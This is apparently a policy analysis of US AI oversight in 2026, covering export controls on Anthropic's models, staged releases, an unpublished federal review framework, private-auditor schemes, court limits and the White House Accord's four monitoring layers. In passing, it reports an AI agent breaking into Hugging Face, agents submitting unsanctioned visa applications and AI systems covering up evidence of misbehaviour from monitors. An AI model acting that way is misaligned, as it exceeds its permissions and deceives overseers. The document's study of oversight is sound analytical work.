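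Anthropic's customers send questions to a model on Anthropic's servers and get answers back, without receiving the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely in this way is not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought it had none. The worldwide reach was also new, since the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

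Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The government withdrew the controls soon afterwards, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, which stayed offline.

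Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

These commitments are loose. As reported, none sets a test that a model must pass, and Anthropic was probably already doing much of what they require. The promise about future models matters most, because it extends an agreement about two products to whatever the company builds next. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The department itself would decide whether either had happened. Lutnick said publicly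 that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), but he did not say how officials had measured that.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked the company to release the model to a small group of partners first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who spoke to Sam Altman on 24 June, wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

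The limited preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5. Altman announced it on social media as "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned open access. The company also said such a process should not become the "long-term default", WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported.

Accounts differ on who chose the first users. According to Axios and the WCCB headline, the government approved them. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published the correspondence that would show whether officials had a say in who could use the product.

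CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and that night the company announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July. A White House official rejected that description in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

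A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the directive of 12 June, which forced an Anthropic model off the market. The directive may still have made the later request harder for OpenAI to refuse.

### The framework that the White House did not publish

The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but the officials did not plan to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it.

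Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended the meetings or were briefed on them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that presents national security risks. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and lets customers use it only through the developer's own service. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security risk" could cover more than hacking, which is all the order's benchmark measures, but nobody outside the process can tell whether officials apply it that broadly.

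The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and expressly does not restrict them after release. This exclusion suits a process in which companies hand over a model under agreed security terms and officials can ask for changes later. It also leaves out some of the models that worry Washington most. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish open models close to the American frontier. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. Another source said it relies on companies wanting to stay in the American government's "good graces", a wish Chinese developers do not share.

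American developers of open models are unsure whether they could submit one to the government if they wanted to, as Nolan (2026) found in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, even though open models face fewer obligations.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. A nearly finished model lets them test what the public will get, including the safeguards, whereas an early version might gain or lose abilities in later training. With any check made only at release, however, the developer's own staff and software agents may already have been using the model for months.

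During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials from several agencies take part. The sources also told Axios that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff, which would mean the framework covers internal use as well as release. Without the framework's text, the phrase might equally refer to government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders who could leak a company's secrets.

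According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, officials had shown the final version at the meeting but had not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies were working partly from memory. Participants still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. One source said the definition of a frontier model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The final version also had no procedure for reporting incidents to the public, a gap that the Hugging Face break-in had made obvious.

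In a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for enforceable AI rules, 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories, who ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for security, but asked them to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. One of their complaints was that secrecy favours the largest laboratories. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

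### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, was the first major release known to have followed the framework. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed it. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the review a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He did not say how long the review took or whether officials had asked for changes.

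OpenAI again used a staged release. A limited set of organisations got Astra first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had its own reason for caution, because Astra was the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity. This rating means a model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests.

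Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted it to vetted cybersecurity experts through the Fairwind Program, giving no date for general release. Google said it was voluntarily giving the government early access (Arab News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*), which BOL News describes as part of the government's voluntary process (*Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*). In July, Google had also shared a smaller model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, with the government before release (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

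In June officials had to ask OpenAI for a staged release, but by September OpenAI and Google were staging releases without any reported request. The companies may have learned what officials expected, or they may have come to share officials' view of the danger. Fear of the government cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April, when there was no order to comply with.

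### The case for calling it licensing

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest argument that this amounts to licensing. Conner argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one. In his account, the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. He also argues that the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every later model, because any developer asked to cooperate knows what may happen if it refuses.

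Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits, which he considers more dangerous under a president with a record of retaliation. He points to the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic and imagines officials giving one party or company preferential access to new models. He wants Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

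People with quite different politics use the same label. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. Thierer would prefer less control over AI, whereas Conner would prefer control written into law.

The administration says companies decide for themselves. It cites the disclaimer in the order and describes all testing and meetings as voluntary. Discussing GPT-5.6, a source told Axios that the government was not suddenly intervening more heavily and that this was how it handled "models of that caliber". On this account, companies share their models because they want the government's expertise and goodwill, and the order sets no penalty for refusing.

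### How far the arrangement resembles a licence

The two sides describe the same events, so the arrangement can be compared with a licence part by part, starting with what needs consent. The framework covers closed models of a certain capability shortly before release. It does not cover training, and it probably does not cover internal use unless Nolan's reading is right. At most, it resembles a release licence for a few companies' most capable models.

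These controls differ most from a licence in that no official has published a standard for passing. A licence applicant normally knows what it has to show. The NSA director's threshold determines which models officials will examine, but not what result would make them object. Anthropic learned its conditions only after its models had gone offline, and GPT-5.6 went on general release after tests whose pass mark, if there was one, remains unknown. Conner's claim that the administration sets standards therefore goes beyond the evidence. The administration has exercised discretion, which gives companies less to rely on than a standard would.

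The resemblance is close on checking developers' claims, since CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and government officials reviewed Astra. But responsibility is spread so widely that a company with a complaint would struggle to know whom to contact. The NSA director is in charge of the threshold, two White House offices asked for the GPT-5.6 restriction, and the Commerce Secretary released Anthropic's models.

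The dispute is mainly about sanctions. The order contains none, but for eighteen days in June Anthropic was legally required to obtain an export licence before any foreigner could use its models. The term "de facto" understates this requirement, because the government claimed a statute as its authority, even if a court might have found that the statute did not authorise it. The department says it can reimpose the requirement, and other developers have to assume that it could send them a similar letter.

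No company is known to have been punished for declining review. The reported reason for the Anthropic directive was a jailbreak, and no account of the episode mentions a request that Anthropic had refused, although Conner writes of an administration "punishing companies for not complying with its requests". OpenAI agreed to what officials asked in June. No developer is known to have refused a review and launched a covered model anyway, so it is unclear how the government would respond.

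The sanction's legal basis is also weak, because it depends on treating a conversation with a model as an export, which contradicts the department's published advice. If a court rejected that reading, the threat behind the voluntary process would be much weaker, at least until Congress passed something like the Remote Access Security Act.

The officials face little oversight. A licensing statute would normally give a rejected applicant reasons and an appeal, but the order gives companies no enforceable rights. The benchmark is classified, the framework is unpublished, and the public learned of the 12 June directive from Anthropic rather than the government. A court challenge to the export controls remained possible, as Legion LegalTech showed, but the government can end such a case by lifting the controls before a judge rules on the main question. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of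 the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported.

"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. Its developer planned a general release, gave it up at officials' request and went ahead once they were satisfied. The White House's statement that timing rests "entirely with the companies" is hard to reconcile with that sequence, and harder still with Lutnick's letter to Anthropic a week earlier. The term fits Astra and Argon less clearly. Both developers call their participation voluntary, and no report describes officials holding either model back. Neither developer refused the review, so it is unclear whether they were free to launch without it.

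## Oversight by private bodies that the government licenses

The reviews of GPT-5.6 and Astra depended on officials who could test a frontier model, and governments employ few such people. Delegated oversight reduces the need for them because the government licenses a private body to supervise the developer. Officials then have to judge whether that body does its job well, which may be easier than judging whether a model is safe.

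Either level can fail on its own, since a developer can mislead a competent checker, and an incompetent or compliant checker can mislead the government. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are one example of this two-level design, which is older than the bill. The design's main versions differ over whether developers must take part and what they gain if they do.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, develop a proposal they first released in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the proposal would put under supervision.

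Hadfield and Clark see two shortcomings in existing approaches. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough, so they often leave the details to standards bodies outside government. Those bodies then make choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for a more useful product, without answering to voters. Hadfield and Clark would have government choose the goals and leave the methods to a market.

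The government first sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI system approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. A private regulator then applies for a licence and must show that its methods achieve the outcome. A regulator that wanted to oversee AI in hiring, for example, would have to show that the employers it supervised met the government's goal on discrimination.

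Companies in the regulated industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one. The regulators compete on cost and method. A regulator can write rules, inspect its clients and penalise violations in the traditional way, or it can build new tools. Hadfield and Clark describe a regulator that requires banks to let its software sample their transactions and check their AI systems automatically. They doubt that the public sector would develop such tools.

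The government audits the private regulators against the outcomes it set and revokes the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve them. It also makes rules to keep the regulators competing and to stop them from offering leniency to win business.

Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to work across borders, with a licence from each jurisdiction. Governments could agree to accept one another's tests, or set different outcomes and pay more for a regulator willing to meet them. Countries could then share a testing industry without first agreeing on a treaty.

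Public goals are harder to separate from private methods for frontier models than for banks. A government might require that no model give "serious help" to someone making a biological weapon. The private regulator would still have to decide how much help is serious, which testers to use and how often a model may fail, and each decision affects how much risk the public bears. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every case. Their numerical examples involve events frequent enough to count, such as fraudulent transactions, whereas the worst harms from frontier models would be rare.

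### A voluntary certificate with legal protection

Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers as companies, sets out a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer can ask a private body to certify that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. Certified developers get a safe harbour from tort claims (private lawsuits for harm) when the harm comes from a customer's misuse of their model.

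Under Ball's safe harbour, a pensioner defrauded by a criminal using a certified developer's model could still sue the criminal, who may be impossible to find, but could not recover the money from the developer by arguing that it should have prevented the fraud. The safe harbour would not affect claims under civil rights and consumer protection law. It would apparently not have helped OpenAI after its agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, since no customer had misused anything.

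A public commission would license the private bodies, audit them and decide periodically whether to renew their licences. It could license as many as it saw fit, and the bodies could compete on price, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance. Ball thinks they could also pass safety research between developers, which risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly.

Because the scheme is optional, developers will join only if it leaves them better off. If courts seldom hold developers liable for what customers do, the safe harbour is worth little and few developers will pay for it. If courts often do, many will join, but the public gives up a strong deterrent in exchange for the private body's supervision. Participation is therefore likely to be highest where the public has most to lose from a weak certifier. An optional scheme also does nothing about a reckless developer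 that would rather risk being sued. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory scheme would at least place that developer under a regulator's supervision.

### Why a strict regulator may lose clients

Both designs let developers choose who supervises them. An example with invented figures shows the problem with this. Suppose the government licenses two private regulators, Alder and Birch, and three large developers must each hire one of them. Alder supervises two of the developers and some smaller firms, and earns $50 million a year. Its largest client pays $20 million of that, or 40%. Birch supervises the third large developer. The government cannot observe how carefully either regulator works. It sees only disasters, and it revokes a regulator's licence if a client causes one.

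Alder can test its largest client's models leniently or strictly. Strict testing lowers the models' chance of causing a disaster in any year from 2% to 1%. Alder makes $10 million a year in profit and values its licence at ten years' profit, or $100 million. Strict testing therefore saves Alder an expected $1 million a year, which is 1% of $100 million.

But strict testing delays the client's releases, and the client can move to Birch. Alder would then lose $20 million in fees and save perhaps $5 million in staff costs, a net loss of $15 million in the first year alone. If Alder thinks the chance of losing the client is above about 7%, it does better by being lenient. Birch can make the same calculation about its own clients, so each regulator has a reason to be slightly more lenient than the other.

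If a disaster would cost $10 billion, strict testing saves the public an expected $100 million a year, a hundred times what it saves Alder.

Periodic relicensing would help little, because a lenient regulator usually has the same clean record as a strict one. Over a five-year licence, Alder has about a 90% chance of a clean record with this client if it is lenient and 95% if it is strict. An official who initially thought Alder equally likely to be lenient or strict would still put the chance that it was lenient at 49% after five clean years.

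Some developers might prefer a strict regulator because customers, insurers or courts would trust its certificate more. That would weaken the pressure on regulators to be lenient, but only if these outsiders could tell a strict regulator from a lenient one, and they would know no more than the government does.

One remedy is for the government to assign each developer to a regulator for a fixed term, instead of letting the developer choose. Alder could then be strict without fear of losing its client. This would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, although regulators could still compete for a place on the government's list.

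With pooled fees, developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay the regulators. Pooling achieves little if a regulator's pay still depends on which developers choose it, since Alder would lose the same $20 million when its client left. Pooling works if the government also assigns regulators to developers, or if the fund gives each regulator a fixed budget.

Assignment and pooling remove the penalty for strictness without adding much reward. Alder would still gain only $1 million a year from strict testing, so it would skip the extra tests if they cost more than that. To reward strictness, the government needs to measure something that happens more often than disasters. It could plant known faults in test models and count how many each regulator finds. Suppose a strict regulator finds each fault with 90% probability and a lenient one with 60%, and the government plants 20 a year.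 With a pass mark of 16, it would misjudge a regulator of either type only about one time in twenty, so it would learn far more from one year of these tests than from five years without a disaster.

Planted faults test only for dangers that someone has already thought of. Private regulators would also learn what the planted faults look like and concentrate on those. Repeating a random sample of audits with a second team would be harder to game, but it would cost more, and the government would need access to another competent team.

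### State laws in California and Illinois

Three state laws from 2026 adopt parts of this approach. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed one on 7 July, and California governor Gavin Newsom signed the other two on 9 September. The comparison below follows the signed texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

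| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the checker? | The state's Government Operations Agency designates it as expert. | The same agency registers it. | No one. The developer picks an auditor that fits the law's description. |
| Must a developer hire one? | No | No, but only registered auditors may check compliance with state law. | Yes, every year, if it has trained a frontier model and earns more than $500 million a year. |
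| Who pays? | The developer, at market rates | The client | The developer |
| What gets published? | The agency's criteria | The auditor's registration details | A summary and a redacted audit report |
| What protection does the developer gain? | A court may take the audit into account. | None | None from the audit itself |
| When does it start? | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

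SB 813 began much closer to Ball's proposal. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, was the bill's source, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). According to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, the version introduced in February 2025 had the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year terms. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have protected developers in lawsuits over certified models. A later version would have set up a commission to write both minimum standards and more demanding ones, according to a California Assembly analysis.

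The signed law requires the Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. It has no commission, certification of models or presumption. The organisations must submit a yearly report on their methods, funding and governance to the agency and the legislature, with redactions where secrecy is necessary. The law does not require them to publish their findings on any particular model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a voluntary framework.

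*California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the senator's website, gives January 2028 as the deadline for the state to certify the organisations. The legislation sets that date only for the application rules, the criteria and the procedures for removing a designation, so the state could designate the first organisation later.

The legal benefit is now slight. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause applies whatever the audit found. A developer could cite an audit as evidence of care, and an injured person could use the same audit to argue that the developer knew about a fault and did nothing. A developer that hoped for a safe harbour has little reason to volunteer for an audit.

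From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering. Applicants supply their qualifications, the standards they use and the basis for any claims about their accuracy. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law bans unregistered auditors but does not require the agency to test whether applicants are competent, so the scheme works more like registration than licensing.

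Its rules on independence are more specific. An auditor may not check its own work, and a person may not audit a company if they had a major role in its relevant operations as an employee during the previous 12 months. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The signed version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, so an auditor can give a company a favourable report and then apply to work there.

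Of the three laws, only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo an outside audit. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* calls this the first American requirement that someone other than an AI company check the company's safety claims. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and have an auditor examine each year whether they complied with the law.

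Each developer writes its own plan, however. The law lists subjects the plan must address, including dangers from models that the company uses only internally, but it does not specify how much danger is acceptable. In Hadfield and Clark's terms, the government has required a check without setting the outcome, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had complied fully with an inadequate plan.

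The auditor, whom the developer pays, is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report itself, but the law allows the developer to redact that version too, so the office that enforces the law may know less than the auditor.

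Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These fines are small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and may have less effect than the fear that a published audit will alarm customers or investors.

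None of the three laws solves Alder's problem. SB 813 and the Illinois law forbid fees that depend on the result, so a developer cannot pay only for a pass, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year. None of the three limits the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client, assigns auditors to developers or pools audit fees. California's agency could address dependence on a single client in its criteria for SB 813, since the law requires it to consider whether financial relationships affect an organisation's judgement.

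Funding is already a problem for voluntary checks. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the article on the senator's website. METR's investigators also relied on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. METR might have struggled to do the work without help from the company it was investigating, though that does not mean the investigation was biased.

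### Europe's code of practice

The European Union uses industry knowledge to write rules but leaves enforcement to a public office. Its AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models, and Article 56 provides for a code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, including model developers, civil society groups and academics. The European Commission published it in July 2025.

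The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer that signs the chapter promises to write a safety framework, assess serious risks before putting a model on the market, report serious incidents and, in most cases, let independent evaluators test the model. It also sends its assessment to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

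The duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must show the AI Office how else it complies. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but doesn't give the company immunity. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

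A developer cannot take its business to a rival of the AI Office, so the office does not face the same pressure as Alder during enforcement. Developers have more influence over the wording of the code than over enforcement. The AI Office also needs enough skilled staff of its own to question a developer's assessment, an expense that American proposals for private regulators try to avoid.

American lawmakers have tried to use the code in their own legislation. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have accepted a developer's commitment to the EU's safety and security requirements as compliance with one of the bill's duties, provided that the developer had a similar safety protocol. The Illinois law that did pass lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law or guidance document, if the state has recognised it and it requires independent audits at least as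 strict as the state's.

### A self-regulatory organisation for AI developers

Developers could also run a single oversight body themselves. In October, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, included self-regulation in his priorities for the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that the White House launched to carry out the Accord. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

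The usual American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

An AI body created with only an official's permission would have neither advantage. Developers could leave when the rules became inconvenient, and those that never joined would have no obligations to it. The Accord, which also provides for external auditors, has only six signatories. If they funded the body equally, each would supply about 17% of its income, and the threat to leave would resemble the one Alder faces. Compulsory membership would remove that threat, but Congress would have to pass a law requiring it.

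Rules agreed among six competitors also raise the antitrust problem that Ball describes. A standard that delayed risky releases might protect the public, or it might spare all six from racing one another. An official's permission does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law. As an intelligence agency, Clayton's office can warn developers about foreign spies, but it does much of its work in secret, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had ever overruled the industry.

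### Constitutional limits in the United States

A federal scheme also has to satisfy the courts, which have long held that Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a public agency supervises that body and has the final say. Courts disagree about how much supervision is enough, most sharply in cases about horseracing.

In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that writes rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* describes how the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the law because the FTC could not review the Authority's policy choices. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FTC cancel, change or add to the Authority's rules.

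The Fifth Circuit ruled against the horseracing law again, while the Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three decisions and told the courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, its recent ruling on a telephone subsidy that a private company helps to administer. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025, but on 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held it unconstitutional for the third time. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reports that the Fifth Circuit based this ruling on the Authority's enforcement powers, which include subpoenas, searches, suspensions and fines. According to *5th Circ. Says FTC Can't Outsource Horse-Racing Enforcement* (Foretek, 2026), the judges thought *Consumers' Research* did not change their earlier conclusion.

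The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again, and Mondaq expected the conflict to return to the Supreme Court. In the meantime, the law remained in force in most of the country, but an injunction blocked the Authority's enforcement in Louisiana.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held, in a preliminary ruling, that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, so a later review might have come too late. The court did not stop FINRA's other enforcement work. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, which left the wider challenge to FINRA's powers with the lower courts.

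These cases make some designs for AI regulation legally safer than others. A private regulator that inspects a developer and reports its findings to an agency, which then decides whether to act, is fairly easy to defend. One that can fine a developer or halt a release on its own, as Hadfield and Clark's regulators might, would invite the objection that succeeded in the Fifth Circuit. A voluntary scheme like Ball's is less exposed to that objection because developers consent to it, though a challenger could still object that a private body decides who gets immunity from lawsuits. SB 813 and the Illinois law give auditors no power to punish anyone, and limits on what Congress may delegate do not directly bind a state legislature.

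An agency with the final say over a private regulator's decisions still needs some of the expertise that delegation was supposed to make unnecessary. If the regulator concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, officials must understand the evidence well enough to confirm or reject that conclusion, perhaps within days. If the agency lacks that expertise and approves whatever the regulator recommends, it is not actually supervising the regulator, and a court may reach the same conclusion.

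The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, argued to the Supreme Court that directors of a private body with significant federal power are officers of the United States, so the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint them. The Fifth Circuit had rejected that argument because the horseracing Authority is private. If the Supreme Court accepted it, Congress could not let private regulators that hold binding federal powers choose their own boards, and those regulators would lose much of their independence from whoever holds office.

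In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the president may remove FTC commissioners without cause. Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* explains that the reasoning also applies to other commissions that exercise executive power, with a possible exception for the Federal Reserve. The same rule would probably apply to Ball's licensing commission if Congress created it, which would make the commission less independent of the president. A president who disliked how a private regulator had treated a favoured developer could dismiss the commissioners who renewed that regulator's licence.

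## Company self-policing under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence avoids these constitutional problems because it gives no government power to any private body. The six companies that signed it on 29 September 2026 promised to check themselves. President Trump, who also signed, called the promise morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

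The text is one page long, with the signatures on a second. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI, a name Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

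### The four layers

Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. A recent incident helps show what each layer could catch. MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026.

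In the first layer, the company monitors its own models during training and deployment. This monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and it should prevent models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". Good controls would have blocked the first visa application, or at least alerted someone before the second.

The second layer is an internal team that checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. If 20 applications went through without an alarm, this team would have to find out why. That may become harder because, according to the non-profit METR, AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. METR wants companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most sensitive security systems.

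In the third layer, the company hires an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work. An outsider might find faults that staff missed or chose not to report. However, Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Different auditors could therefore test different things, and nobody could compare their results.

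The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board. It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they report. It could catch a fault that managers knew about but did not fix because doing so would delay a launch.

The company appoints all four, and the first three report to the board committee. The committee has no duty to report to anyone else, so a serious finding could stay inside the company. The text also doesn't define "independent". At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him.

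The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A company whose controls were designed to stop only clumsy attacks could pass the audit even if a skilled agent bypassed them. The Illinois audit law has a similar weakness, but it at least requires the developer to publish a summary. The Accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model.

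The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which might eventually give auditors something more definite to check. They accepted that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests models.

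Trump announced that the Force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect the interests of all Americans. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

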